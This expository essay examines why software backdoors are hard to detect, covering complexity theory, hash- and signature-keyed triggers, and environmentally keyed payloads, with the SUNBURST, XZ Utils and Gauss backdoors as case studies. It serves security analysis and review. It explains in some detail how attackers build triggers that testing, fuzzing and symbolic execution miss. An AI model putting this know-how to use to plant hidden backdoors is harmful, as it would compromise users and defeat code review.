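The undecidability proofs assume that a program can keep writing to fresh memory forever. Every real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so whether a program running on it will halt is decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory, including the bits that record which instruction comes next, has at most 2ᵐ states. If it is still running after 2ᵐ steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, so an observer who waits that long can always tell whether it has hung. But waiting that long is infeasible in practice, because even for one kilobyte of memory, 2ᵐ has 2,467 digits.

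### The limits that make the question decidable

Making the backdoor question decidable requires limiting the input length and also either the running time or the memory. Guaranteed termination is not enough, because the question is undecidable even for the step-counting login program B, which always finishes. Limiting only the input length is not enough either, because even if users could type only one character, no algorithm could tell for every machine M whether the login program that waits for M to halt ever admits anyone.

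If a program stops within T steps and has at most N states, a checker can run it on every permitted input and compare each result with the specification. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) makes this point and describes such enumeration as the foundation of bounded model checking, which searches all runs up to a chosen length for errors.

Termination alone makes some questions easier. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, notes that Rice's theorem is false for primitive recursive functions, which need only loops of known length. For example, one run shows whether a login program of this kind admits "bob". Rice remarked that his theorem still holds for these functions, but he was referring to the whole set of numbers that a function lists, which no finite number of runs reveals. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like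 theorem for primitive recursive functions*, identifies exactly which properties are decidable for classes of programs like these. As B shows, the property "follows the specification on every input" is undecidable for them.

### The cost of trying every input

Suppose a tester can run a program on a billion inputs a second. A 32-bit input, which can hold four characters, has about 4.3 billion possible values, so exhaustive testing takes about 4 seconds. Each extra bit doubles the time, so a 64-bit input would take about 585 years. A million such machines could finish that job in about five hours, but a 128-bit input would take them about 10¹⁶ years, nearly 800,000 times the age of the universe.

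These figures assume that the program's behaviour depends only on the current input. If it also depends on the clock, the tester has to try every input at every clock setting. If the program remembers earlier inputs, like the login module that misbehaves on every tenth attempt, the tester has to try sequences of inputs, and a sequence of ten 32-bit inputs has 320 bits.

### Finding a trigger as a satisfiability problem

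A reviewer who has the code might do better than trying every input. Complexity theorists study how much better using Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn n input bits into an output. Circuits have no loops, but if a program's inputs and running time are limited, one can turn it into a circuit by writing out each loop as many times as it could run.

If the program P and the specification S are both written as circuits, a few extra gates can combine them into a circuit D that runs both on the same input and outputs 1 whenever they disagree. The inputs that make D output 1 are exactly the triggers, so P has a backdoor if some input makes D output 1. Deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1 is the circuit satisfiability problem.

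This problem belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Here the proof is a trigger, which can be checked by running D on it. Circuit satisfiability is also NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody knows of one, and whether one exists is the P versus NP problem.

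In general, detecting backdoors is at least as hard as circuit satisfiability. For any circuit C, someone can write a program that opens a disabled account, which the specification lets nobody use, to anyone who types an x with C(x) = 1. This program has a backdoor exactly when C is satisfiable, so a fast backdoor checker would also solve circuit satisfiability quickly.

Such a checker would also find a trigger. One could fix the first input bit to 0 and ask whether a trigger remains. If so, the bit stays 0, and otherwise it must be 1. Repeating this for each bit of a 64-bit input reveals a trigger after 64 questions.

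Deciding whether a circuit has no backdoor is coNP-complete, because deciding whether it has one is NP-complete. A record of all 2ⁿ runs would prove that a circuit is clean but would be far too long to check. Many clean circuits have much shorter proofs. If every clean circuit had a proof that could be checked in polynomial time, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. This resembles the unbounded case, where a search can confirm any backdoor but no procedure can confirm every clean program.

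Researchers have also tried to establish how much an algorithm could improve on exhaustive search. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", each on at most three variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(αn) steps in the worst case, for some constant α > 0. According to *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), most researchers then believed it.

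On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). This grows more slowly than 2^(αn) for any fixed α > 0, but much faster than any power of n, so the result doesn't settle P versus NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof checker Lean confirmed a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described the claim as still under review.

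A reviewer would gain little even if the proofs are correct. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paper says the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice. Applying the result to code is also a problem, because the standard way of turning a circuit into a 3-SAT problem adds a variable for every gate. For a program with a 64-bit input and 100,000 gates, the number of variables, n, is therefore about 100,000. Taken at face value, Aaronson's formula gives a number of steps with more than 10,000 digits, while trying every input takes 2⁶⁴ runs, a number with 20 digits.

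### Loops and limited memory

Writing out loops can make a circuit far longer than the program it came from. A few lines of code can count to 2⁶⁴ and then open a root shell, but the circuit would contain 2⁶⁴ copies of the loop body. Checking for backdoors can therefore be harder than satisfiability when difficulty is measured against the length of the original program.

For programs limited to m bits of memory, the question is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, regardless of time. A checker can simulate the program on one input while counting the steps. If the count passes 2ᵐ, the program must be in a loop, so the checker moves on to the next input and reuses the same memory. The checker needs little more memory than the program does, but an enormous amount of time. PSPACE includes all of NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists expect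 it to be larger.

*Analysis of Boolean Programs* examines how hard it is to determine whether a program whose variables can only be true or false can ever reach a given line, such as one that opens a shell. If the program has procedures but no direct or indirect recursion, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. If recursion is allowed, the list of unfinished calls can grow without limit, and the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete. It is still decidable, but every algorithm for it provably takes exponential time on some programs, whether or not P equals NP. The recursive case is this hard because each variable can double the number of states, and an efficient algorithm exists for programs without variables.

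### A version of Rice's theorem for circuits

Every semantic property of circuits is decidable, because one can run a circuit on all its inputs. Several researchers have therefore looked for a version of Rice's theorem in which "infeasible" replaces "undecidable". Simply swapping the words doesn't work, because a single run is enough to decide some non-trivial semantic properties, such as whether a circuit outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0.

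*Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory* (Borchert and Stephan, 1996) avoids this by considering only properties that depend on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. For the circuit D, this is the number of triggers, so "has no trigger", "has exactly one trigger" and "has an odd number of triggers" all qualify. The paper proves that deciding any non-trivial property of this kind is at least as hard as any problem in UP, the part of NP in which a "yes" always has exactly one proof. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) reports that later work strengthened this to NP-hardness. A reviewer therefore can't make the problem easy by asking a different non-trivial question about the number of triggers.

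Barak, Goldreich and colleagues point out in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010) that the question about the all-zero input is easy for someone who can only run the circuit, without seeing its gates. They conjecture that whenever an efficient algorithm can decide a semantic property by reading the circuit, another efficient algorithm can decide it by running the circuit on chosen inputs, knowing only the circuit's size. Later authors call this the Black-Box Hypothesis.

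If the hypothesis is true, no efficient method of reading code can find backdoors in all circuits. Someone who can only run a circuit needs about 2ⁿ tries to find a single trigger, because the circuit behaves normally on every other input. Circuit satisfiability would therefore have no efficient algorithm, and P would differ from NP, so the hypothesis is at least as hard to prove as that conjecture. Chapman and Williams (2021) call the hypothesis "a major open problem" in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*.

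Barak and colleagues did disprove a stronger version, assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random inputs. This version covers questions that an algorithm has to answer correctly only for certain circuits. They built a family of circuits, each with a secret bit. Anyone with the code of any circuit that computes the same function as a member of the family can efficiently recover that member and its secret bit. But someone who can only run the circuit can't efficiently guess the bit noticeably better than chance. So for these circuits, reading the code reveals something about the function that testing can't.

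Partial results also support the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that certain kinds of counterexample would lead to surprisingly fast methods for circuit satisfiability. Chapman and Williams proved a version for a very weak analyst, limited to circuits with a fixed number of layers. Their proof starts from a function f that such an analyst can't compute. For any y, they build a circuit that first computes f(y), then behaves like a clean program if the result is 0 and like a backdoored one if it is 1. An analyst who could tell the two cases apart would have computed f(y), which is impossible. The result has little bearing on real review tools, because an analyst this weak can't even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

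### Worst cases and average cases

NP-completeness describes the worst case. If P differs from NP, every algorithm for satisfiability is slow on some circuits, but an algorithm may still be fast on nearly all the circuits that people write. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams said that satisfiability is "solved all the time in practice" and is now used as an engine for verification.

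The secret password in the doctored sudo, "let_me_in", has nine characters, or 72 bits. Trying every string of that length would take about 150,000 years at a billion a second, but a solver can extract the password directly from the comparison in the code.

A proof that finding backdoors is NP-hard should not by itself worry a reviewer much, because an attacker has to produce a particular program that is hard to analyse and also know its trigger, without which the backdoor is useless. If the trigger is the solution to a random 3-SAT problem that is hard to solve, the attacker can't find it either.

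He could choose the solution first and build the problem around it, but a careless construction reveals the solution. Suppose he assigns secret true or false values to the variables, then repeatedly picks three variables at random and joins them with "or", putting "not" before some, all or none of them. Each set of three variables allows eight such conditions, and he picks at random from the seven that the secret values satisfy. Each variable appears in the form that its secret value makes true in four of those seven, and in the opposite form in three. With enough conditions, anyone can recover the secret values by counting which form of each variable is more common.

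Cryptography provides better constructions. An attacker can pick two random prime numbers of 1,024 bits each, multiply them, and store only the product in the program. The program opens a shell for anyone who enters a divisor of the product other than 1 and the product itself. The attacker knows two such divisors, the primes he started with. A reviewer can confirm that a trigger exists, because fast tests show that the product isn't prime. But to find a trigger, the reviewer would have to factor the product, and no published algorithm for ordinary computers can do this in a feasible time for typical products of this size.

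Multiplying large primes is a candidate one-way function, as are the hash functions used to store passwords. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP would imply that one-way functions exist. The attacker relies on a stronger assumption, that the problem is hard for randomly chosen secrets and not just in the worst case.

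## Triggers keyed to a secret, and why testing misses them

A hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length output, called the input's hash. SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, produces 256 bits. The same input always has the same hash, but changing one letter of the input changes about half of the output bits, and nobody knows how to predict which ones without computing the new hash. A computer can hash a short input in well under a microsecond. Finding a preimage, an input that produces a given hash, is much harder. For SHA-256, no published method does this noticeably faster than guessing inputs and hashing each one.

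An attacker can therefore put a trigger into a program without revealing it to people who read the program.

### One-way functions and min-entropy

A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random inputs. More precisely, a randomized algorithm receives f(x) for a random n-bit x and succeeds if it returns any input that f maps to f(x). Inverting f is infeasible if every such algorithm that runs in polynomial time has a negligible chance of success, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c as n grows. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Cryptographers trust SHA-256 because more than two decades of attempts to invert it have failed.

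The definition's guarantee holds only if x is random. If the secret is either "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Min-entropy measures how hard a secret is to guess. *Min entropy*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the most likely value. If a secret has k bits of min-entropy, the best single guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The result of 128 fair coin tosses has 128 bits.

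Ordinary entropy, which averages over all possible values, can make a weak secret look strong. Suppose an attacker uses "password" half the time and 128 random bits otherwise. The ordinary entropy is about 65 bits, but a tester who tries "password" succeeds half the time, so the min-entropy is only 1 bit.

A one-way function can reveal a secret even when the secret has high min-entropy. Let g be a one-way function, and let f copy the first half of its input to the output and apply g to the second half. Then f is also one-way, because inverting it means inverting g. But if the secret is 128 random bits followed by 128 zeros, the output of f contains all the random bits unchanged. Nobody has found such a weakness in SHA-256. Cryptographers usually assume that its output on each new input is as unpredictable as fresh coin tosses, and the calculations that follow do too.

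### A branch that opens for one hash

Suppose an attacker picks 128 random bits as a secret trigger s, computes the hash c of s, and writes c into a login program. The program hashes whatever the user enters. If the result equals c, the backdoor opens a root shell, and otherwise the program follows its specification. The program is short, always finishes quickly, and can reject long inputs, so the undecidability proofs don't apply to it.

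A tester who doesn't know s has at most a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of hitting it with any one test, and at most an N/2¹²⁸ chance with N tests. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't improve these odds, because until a test succeeds, the program responds exactly as a clean one would, and the tester learns only that the inputs tried so far were wrong. A million machines that each ran a billion tests a second for a year would have about a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of finding the trigger.

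Another input could have the same hash as s, but the probability for each wrong input is only 1 in 2²⁵⁶, which is too small to affect these figures. But with a 32-bit hash, a random input would open the shell about once in 4.3 billion tries, no matter how long s was. The attacker therefore needs both a long hash and a secret with high min-entropy.

*Highly-Effective Backdoors for Hash Functions and Beyond* (Bellare, Riepel and Shea, 2024) describes two properties that the planter of a backdoor wants, which are utility, meaning that the planter can use it, and exclusivity, meaning that nobody else can. The vsFTPd backdoor had utility but no exclusivity, because it let in anyone who typed a smiley. A backdoor that checks its trigger against a stored hash has both, at least until the planter uses it. The paper also describes an earlier design by Fischlin, Janson and Mazaheri that applies the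 same idea to a hash function. The design's public key is the output of a one-way function on a secret, and the hash function behaves abnormally only on inputs that the one-way function maps to that key.

### Why fuzzers and solvers get no closer

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that change the path a run takes through the program, and even small changes count, according to AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*. Hashing causes no such changes, because a standard implementation of SHA-256 runs the same instructions for every input of a given length. The fuzzer therefore can't distinguish a nearly correct guess from any other wrong guess.

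Splitting the comparison into single bytes lets a fuzzer find a plain constant one byte at a time, but it doesn't help with c. After about 256 tries, the fuzzer finds an input whose hash has the right first byte, and keeps that input. But any change to the input scrambles the whole hash, including the byte that was right. Matching two bytes therefore takes about 65,536 tries, and four bytes about 4.3 billion. Each further byte multiplies the number of tries by 256, so the fuzzer does no better than random guessing.

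Some fuzzers copy constants from the program's comparisons into the input. This would immediately find "let_me_in" in the doctored sudo. It fails here because the program hashes the input before comparing it, and the hash of the copied constant doesn't match the constant itself.

AFL++'s *Known limitations & areas for improvement* says that the fuzzer reaches little code behind encryption, checksums or cryptographic signatures, and suggests commenting out the check. The project also describes a build setting, with "unsafe for production" in its name, that lets developers skip such checks only during fuzzing. A tester who removed the check from the login program would see the root shell open at once, unless the attacker had also encrypted the payload. But the tester would have to find the check first, and removing it would reveal the payload but not the trigger.

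Symbolic execution finds the branch, but its solver must then find an x whose hash is c, which is the preimage problem. *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (2017) uses a branch of this kind, with the older hash function SHA-1, as an example of code that such tools generally can't handle. Researchers can now produce two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash, but that doesn't help a solver, which has to match a hash that someone else chose.

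The same work mentions TaintScope, a tool that separates the variables involved in cryptographic functions from the rest and searches for their values by fuzzing. This can work when the input carries its own checksum, as a PNG image does, because a tool can choose the image data, compute the checksum, and write it into the file. If the program instead compares the result with a constant in its own code, the tool can't set that value through the input and has to find an input that produces it.

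Kokkonis and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that new code that no fuzzer reaches may attract attention, because many projects publish reports of which code their fuzzers reach. They suggest this may be why the attackers behind the XZ Utils backdoor disabled the project's routine fuzzing. Unreached code is only a weak clue to a backdoor, though, because fuzzing reached only about a third of the relevant code, on average, in the changes the researchers examined.

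### Secrets short enough to guess

Suppose the secret is eight random lower-case letters. There are 26⁸ (about 2.1 × 10¹¹) possibilities, or 37.6 bits of min-entropy. Trying them all at 1,000 logins a second would take a tester about six and a half years. Someone who has read the code can instead copy c and hash candidates on their own machine, without using the login program. At a billion hashes a second, they would finish in three and a half minutes.

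Systems that store passwords slow this down by repeating the hash. If the program hashes its input a million times, a login takes a fraction of a second longer. A machine that computes a billion hashes a second can then try only 1,000 candidates a second, so the search again takes more than six years. A longer secret slows the search more. Searching for a secret of twenty random letters would take a million machines, at a billion hashes a second each, about 630,000 years.

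SUNBURST is a real backdoor whose hashed conditions analysts recovered by guessing. Attackers planted it in SolarWinds Orion, a network management product, and it became public in December 2020. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, explain that it first hashed the name of the process it was running in and compared the result with a stored 64-bit number. The required name was "solarwinds.businesslayerhost", so a tester who loaded the infected file into another program would have seen no malicious behavior. SUNBURST also hashed the names of other programs, services and drivers on the machine, and if a hash was on its stored lists, it held back or tried to disable the service.

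Check Point Research's *SUNBURST, TEARDROP and the NetSec New Normal* (2020) prints the recovered names, mostly those of security and analysis tools such as wireshark and windbg, and reports that the full list has over 200 entries. A search of the code for "wireshark" would have found nothing. The attackers also labelled the hashes "timestamps" so that they would look harmless to anyone reading the code.

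The hashes could not protect the names for long, because the names of security tools are public and an analyst can hash every plausible one. The hash function, FNV-1a, was also designed for fast look-ups, not to resist inversion. The attackers combined each result with another fixed number, but according to Eckels and colleagues this only meant that analysts had to write their own guessing tools.

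Anyone can check a recovered name by hashing it, and a wrong name is unlikely to match by accident. If someone tried all 2.1 × 10¹¹ strings of eight letters against one 64-bit hash, the chance of a false match would be about 1 in 90 million. Check Point Research's printed list still contains mistakes. It gives two different hashes for "peview" and two for "sysmon64", but a hash function gives each name only one hash, so at least one entry in each pair has the wrong name.

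SUNBURST used hashes mainly to hide what it was avoiding. To escape testing, it also relied on conditions that needed no secret, such as waiting until its file was about two weeks old. Eckels and colleagues believe that such checks helped it go undetected for seven months.

### What a reader can see

Even if the secret s is strong, a reader of the login program can see the whole mechanism. The code hashes the input, compares the result with a constant, and opens a root shell if they match. This behavior isn't in the specification, so the reader can reject the program without learning s.

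The reader can't always prove that a trigger exists. Suppose the program accepts only 128-bit inputs. If somebody had picked c at random instead of hashing a secret, almost certainly none of the 2¹²⁸ inputs would match it, and the program would be clean. Nobody knows a feasible way to tell such a constant from a real hash. So for this program, deciding whether a trigger exists is as infeasible as finding one, although checking whether a given input is a trigger takes a single run.

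Legitimate programs make the same comparison. In the standard scheme that Bellare and colleagues describe, a server stores a random value called a salt for each user, together with the hash of the password and the salt. At login, the server hashes the submitted password with the same salt and compares the results. This code also has a branch that runs only when the hashes match, and testers can't reach it either. The only difference is that the specification defines whose password it is and what a match should unlock. A reader therefore has to ask who chose the constant and what it permits. A hash that is fixed in the code and belongs to no account lacks the obvious explanation of one in a user table that the administrator can edit.

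A tool that flagged every comparison with a stored hash would raise a false alarm on nearly every login system, but a reviewer who accepted all such comparisons would miss the backdoor.

People may also adopt a scheme after inspection shows that it could contain a backdoor. Dual EC, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency designed and that became an official standard, contained two public constants. Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that anyone who knew a certain mathematical relation between them could predict the generator's output. According to Bellare and colleagues, people noticed this early, but the generator still came into wide use. Bellare and colleagues therefore don't require a backdoor to be undetectable, since a government can get a scheme adopted even when reading it shows that a backdoor could exist.

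### Signatures in place of hashes

A backdoor that checks its trigger against a stored hash exposes the secret when the attacker uses it, because the trigger is the secret itself. Anyone who records that input can then open the shell on any machine running the same program. Bellare and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier backdoored hash functions, in which a single use could reveal the backdoor to everyone.

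Digital signatures remove this weakness. The attacker generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key, which can sign any message, and puts the public key, which can only check signatures, in the program. The program runs a command only if it has a valid signature. Recording a signed command or reading the public key in the code doesn't help anyone sign a new command.

Bellare and colleagues use a signature scheme to build a backdoored hash function with what they call high exclusivity, meaning that even an outsider who has seen the planter use the backdoor many times can't use it in any new way. They prove this assuming that nobody can forge signatures and that the ordinary hash function they start from is sound.

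A recorded command can still work if someone sends it again unchanged. To prevent this, the attacker can make the signature cover something that differs from case to case, such as the identity of the target machine.

A signature check is at least as hard for a tester to get past as a stored hash. Random inputs fail, near misses give the fuzzer no useful feedback, and the solver has to forge a signature. Legitimate programs also use signature checks, for example to verify that a software update comes from its publisher.

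### XZ Utils

On 29 March 2024, Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported a signature-keyed backdoor in the compression library xz, although he had not yet worked out what the backdoor checked. It targeted the OpenSSH server, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH doesn't use xz directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify it in a way that loads the library. As the server started, the planted code found the address of a function the server uses to check a client's key and replaced it with the address of its own code.

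Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, reconstructs what that code did. During a login, the attacker sends an RSA key with a message hidden in its modulus, a very large number that is normally the product of two primes. The planted code first does a calculation on three numbers at the start of the message. The result must be from 0 to 3, and it selects a command. The code then decrypts the rest of the message and checks an Ed448 digital signature. The signed data must include the SHA-256 hash of the server's own public key, so a researcher who captures a command can't replay it against another server. If every check passes, the attacker can log in with any password or run any command with root rights.

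The attackers also hid the 456-bit Ed448 public key by spreading it over 456 ordinary machine instructions, one bit to each. Securelist still recovered it. The code also uses part of this key to decrypt messages, so anyone with the public key can read a captured command, but only the holder of the private key can write a new one.

A tester who sent random keys to an infected server would have had essentially no chance of passing the signature check. Freund noticed the backdoor because, over some weeks, he had seen logins use a lot of processor time and a memory-checking tool report errors. He timed a login that was bound to fail, and it took about 0.8 seconds with the infected library and 0.3 without it. The planted code caused the delay by searching tables of function names in memory, which it did before anybody sent a trigger.

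The backdoor was designed to be hard to study. When Freund started the server by hand, the slowdown at first disappeared. He found that the code ran only under certain conditions, such as when a setting that describes the user's terminal was missing. Asking the server program for its help text took about half a second on his machine without that setting and about a hundredth of a second with it, though a terminal setting should not make such a difference.

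The argument that testing can't find a keyed trigger assumes that the program is indistinguishable from a clean one until the trigger arrives. The xz backdoor didn't meet this condition, because it slowed down every login. A test that compared only the server's answers would have missed it, and a more careful attacker might have avoided the delay.

The backdoor would not have been easy to find by reading the project's source either. Freund found that one necessary line of the build script appeared only in the release archives, not in the public repository. Most of the planted code was in the repository, but it was disguised as compressed test files that no test in version 5.6.0 used. The signature check was visible only in the compiled library.

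### Hash locks in Bitcoin

Forbidding loops makes programs much easier to analyse, but it doesn't remove keyed triggers. Bitcoin attaches a small program, written in a language called Script, to each sum of money. To spend the money, someone must supply inputs that make the program succeed. Script has no loops or recursion, so each instruction runs at most once and every program stops.

A program of a few instructions can implement a hash lock, which releases money to whoever supplies a value with a given hash. Lightning, a payment network built on Bitcoin, uses hash locks with random 256-bit secrets. Everyone can read these programs, and anyone who could find a value that opens one would have a financial reason to do so, but random tests would practically never find such a value.

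Script has a built-in instruction for SHA-256, but it isn't essential. Hashing a short input takes 64 rounds of simple arithmetic, which a programmer could write out one after another as a circuit with roughly 100,000 gates and no loops.

A hash lock is normally part of the specification, since both parties to the payment know about it. It would be a backdoor if somebody told Anna that only her signature could spend her money, but gave her a program that accepted either her signature or a value with a certain hash. Testing the program would not reveal the alternative branch, but Anna could find it by reading the code.

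Hash locks in Bitcoin also have the weakness that led attackers to switch from hashes to signatures. To spend the money, the recipient must broadcast the secret to the network, where anyone can copy it into a rival payment before the first one is final. Lightning's programs therefore require the recipient's signature as well as the secret.

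## How much of a backdoor encryption and obfuscation can hide from a reader

Someone who reads a login program with a hash-checked backdoor learns everything except the value that triggers it. Some disguises hide less, because a patient reader can undo them completely. Encryption can hide the payload as well as the trigger. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its text reveals less. The strongest forms of obfuscation can hide whether the program has a trigger at all.

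### Disguises a reader can undo

Barak and colleagues reprint the winning entry of the 1998 International Obfuscated C Code Contest, a Morse code translator whose text looks like random punctuation. The program contains no secrets, so a reader with enough time can rename the variables, reformat the code and run it piece by piece. A reader can do the same with minified code, in which a tool has removed spaces and shortened names to make the file smaller. If a minified program accepted the password "let_me_in", that string would still be in the text.

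Encryption hides little from a reader if the program contains its own key. In an attack on 3CX, which makes business phone software, the malware AppleJeus kept its libraries encrypted and decrypted parts of them as they loaded. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, includes the 12-character key. A program that has to decrypt itself on every machine must contain its key or fetch it from somewhere, and an analyst can usually get it the same way.

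### Payloads that only the trigger decrypts

Riordan and Schneier (1998), in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, proposed computing the key from the trigger, so that the program doesn't contain the key. In the login program, the attacker could pick 128 random bits, s, as the trigger and encrypt the payload using the hash of s as the key. The program would store the encrypted payload and the hash of the key. It would hash each input to get a candidate key, then hash the candidate and compare the result with the stored hash. If they matched, the program would decrypt the payload and run it. The second hash lets the program check the candidate without storing the key.

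A reader can see that the right input would make this program decrypt and run a block of code, and roughly how long that code is, but not whether the code opens a root shell or prints a greeting. If the cipher is secure and the hash function behaves like a random function, a reader who can't guess s can't distinguish two such programs whose payloads have the same length. But a reviewer can reject the program without decrypting anything, because a login program has no obvious reason to run code that its reviewers can't read.

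Riordan and Schneier's programs search their surroundings for the trigger. In one example, a virus carries encrypted instructions meant only for the network of a company called weaseldyne.com. On each network it reaches, the virus looks up the names of the local machines, hashes each name and tries each hash as the decryption key. An analyst who studies the virus elsewhere can't read the instructions.

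Machine names are often easy to guess, so Riordan and Schneier suggest deriving the key from several names. If the key needs three names in the right order, a virus on a network of 1,000 machines has to try at most a billion combinations, which takes a second at a billion hashes a second. An analyst who knew only that the names came from a billion machines on the internet would have 10²⁷ combinations to try, which would take about 30 billion years at that speed. But an analyst who suspected weaseldyne.com and had a list of its machines could search as fast as the virus. Riordan and Schneier accept that anyone with both the program and the environment that activates it can learn everything.

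A backdoor can also use a date trigger that a tester can't set off by changing the computer's clock. A server holds a secret and each day releases the hash of that secret combined with the date. The programmer gets a key from the server in advance, derived from a future day's value, and encrypts the payload with it. The program regularly requests the current value from the server, but it can't build the key until that day comes. The scheme fails if the server's operator helps the analyst.

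Attackers now use such keys routinely. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails*, last revised in May 2026, lists ten examples of what it calls environmental keying. The malware ROKRAT needs a particular computer name to decrypt important strings, and PowerPunch makes a key from the serial number of a disk volume. In Windows that number has 32 bits, so an analyst who has the encrypted code could try all 4.3 billion values in seconds or minutes. MITRE advises defenders not to block the technique. Attackers can derive a key from almost anything on a computer, and a payload that stays encrypted on the wrong machine does no harm there.

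### Gauss

In 2012, Kaspersky discovered Gauss, a spying program that stole browser passwords and online banking details. Kaspersky Lab (2012) counted more than 2,500 infections since late May of that year, most of them in the Middle East. One module, Godel, travelled on USB sticks and carried an encrypted payload.

Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains how Godel looks for its key. Godel lists the folders in which Windows searches for programs, along with any folder under "Program Files" whose name starts with a character that comes after "z" in the character table, such as "~" or an Arabic or Hebrew letter. It then joins the names in pairs, adds a fixed salt to each pair, applies the hash function MD5, and hashes the result another 10,000 times. If the outcome matches a stored value, Godel repeats the calculation on the same pair with a different salt to get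 the key. Like hashing twice, using two salts prevents the stored value from revealing the key.

Kaspersky's analysts tried millions of combinations of known names without success, then published the hashes, the salts and the start of the encrypted data so that others could try. In *On Gauss* (2012), the cryptographer Matthew Green predicted that nobody would break the payload through a weakness in MD5 or the cipher, although both were old. He expected someone to guess the folder names using graphics processors, because they can compute 10,000 rounds of MD5 quickly.

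The search time depends on the names. Suppose a machine computes ten billion MD5 hashes a second, and so tests about a million pairs a second. If one name is eight random Arabic letters and the other is one of 10,000 common folders, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ pairs, which one machine would take about 120 years to search and a thousand machines would take six weeks. A real product name would be easier to guess than random letters if the analyst knew the product, but the analyst might never find a long name that appears on no public list. In Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*, a researcher named Bencsath said he didn't expect anyone to crack it without more information from victims. Nobody appears to have published a decryption since, and Securelist's article still includes a request for readers' help and no solution.

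Researchers could infer a lot about Godel despite the encryption. It ran from USB sticks, which suggested a target with no internet connection, and it used the same Windows flaw as Stuxnet, the program that had sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. The test on the first letter of the folder name pointed to one unusual piece of software, and Securelist noted that the encrypted part was big enough to hold an attack on industrial equipment. Green thought the designers had learned from Stuxnet, whose unencrypted payload had let researchers work out which equipment it targeted. Encryption hid Godel's exact target, but nobody needed to decrypt the payload to know that Godel should be deleted.

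### Virtual black-box obfuscation

An encrypted payload still leaves a reader the instructions that test for the trigger. An ideal obfuscator would hide those too. Barak and colleagues defined one as an algorithm O that turns any program P into a program O(P) with two properties besides doing the same thing as P:

1. O(P) is at most polynomially longer and slower than P.
2. O(P) is a "virtual black box", meaning that reading it is no more useful than running P. For every efficient algorithm A that reads O(P) and answers yes or no, there must be an efficient algorithm S that knows only the size of P and can run P on inputs of its choice. The probabilities that A and S answer yes may differ only by a negligible amount.

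With such an obfuscator, an attacker wouldn't need a hash. He could add the line "if the input is s, open a root shell" to the login program, with a random 128-bit s, and obfuscate the result. A reviewer couldn't distinguish this program from a clean one by testing it or, because of the second property, by reading it.

Barak and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. The proof uses two random secrets, α and β, and three small programs. C outputs β if its input is α and 0 otherwise. Z always outputs 0. D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

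Suppose someone receives the code of D, together with the code of either C or Z, all of it obfuscated. They can find out which one they have by giving it to D as input, because D outputs 1 for C and (almost certainly) 0 for Z. This works however well the obfuscator has scrambled the text, since the scrambled programs still do the same things. Someone who can only run the programs is stuck. They would have to guess α to get anything but 0 from C, and to get a 1 from D they would have to write a program that outputs β on α. So reading reveals something that testing can't, and the virtual black-box property fails for this pair of programs. Joining the two into one program, with an extra input bit that selects which half to run, gives a single program that no obfuscator can protect. (Circuits need a more elaborate version of D, because a circuit has a fixed input length and the obfuscated C may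 be too long to fit.)

The theorem holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, and a stronger version covers obfuscators whose output may occasionally behave differently from the original.

The theorem gives a reviewer little reassurance. C resembles a program with a backdoor, but the reader can detect it only because it comes with D, which contains the secrets and checks for them. An attacker has no reason to supply anything like D. The theorem rules out a tool that protects every program, but an attacker needs to protect only one. Barak and colleagues say that obfuscation may still be possible for restricted kinds of program or under a weaker definition.

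### Point functions and lockable obfuscation

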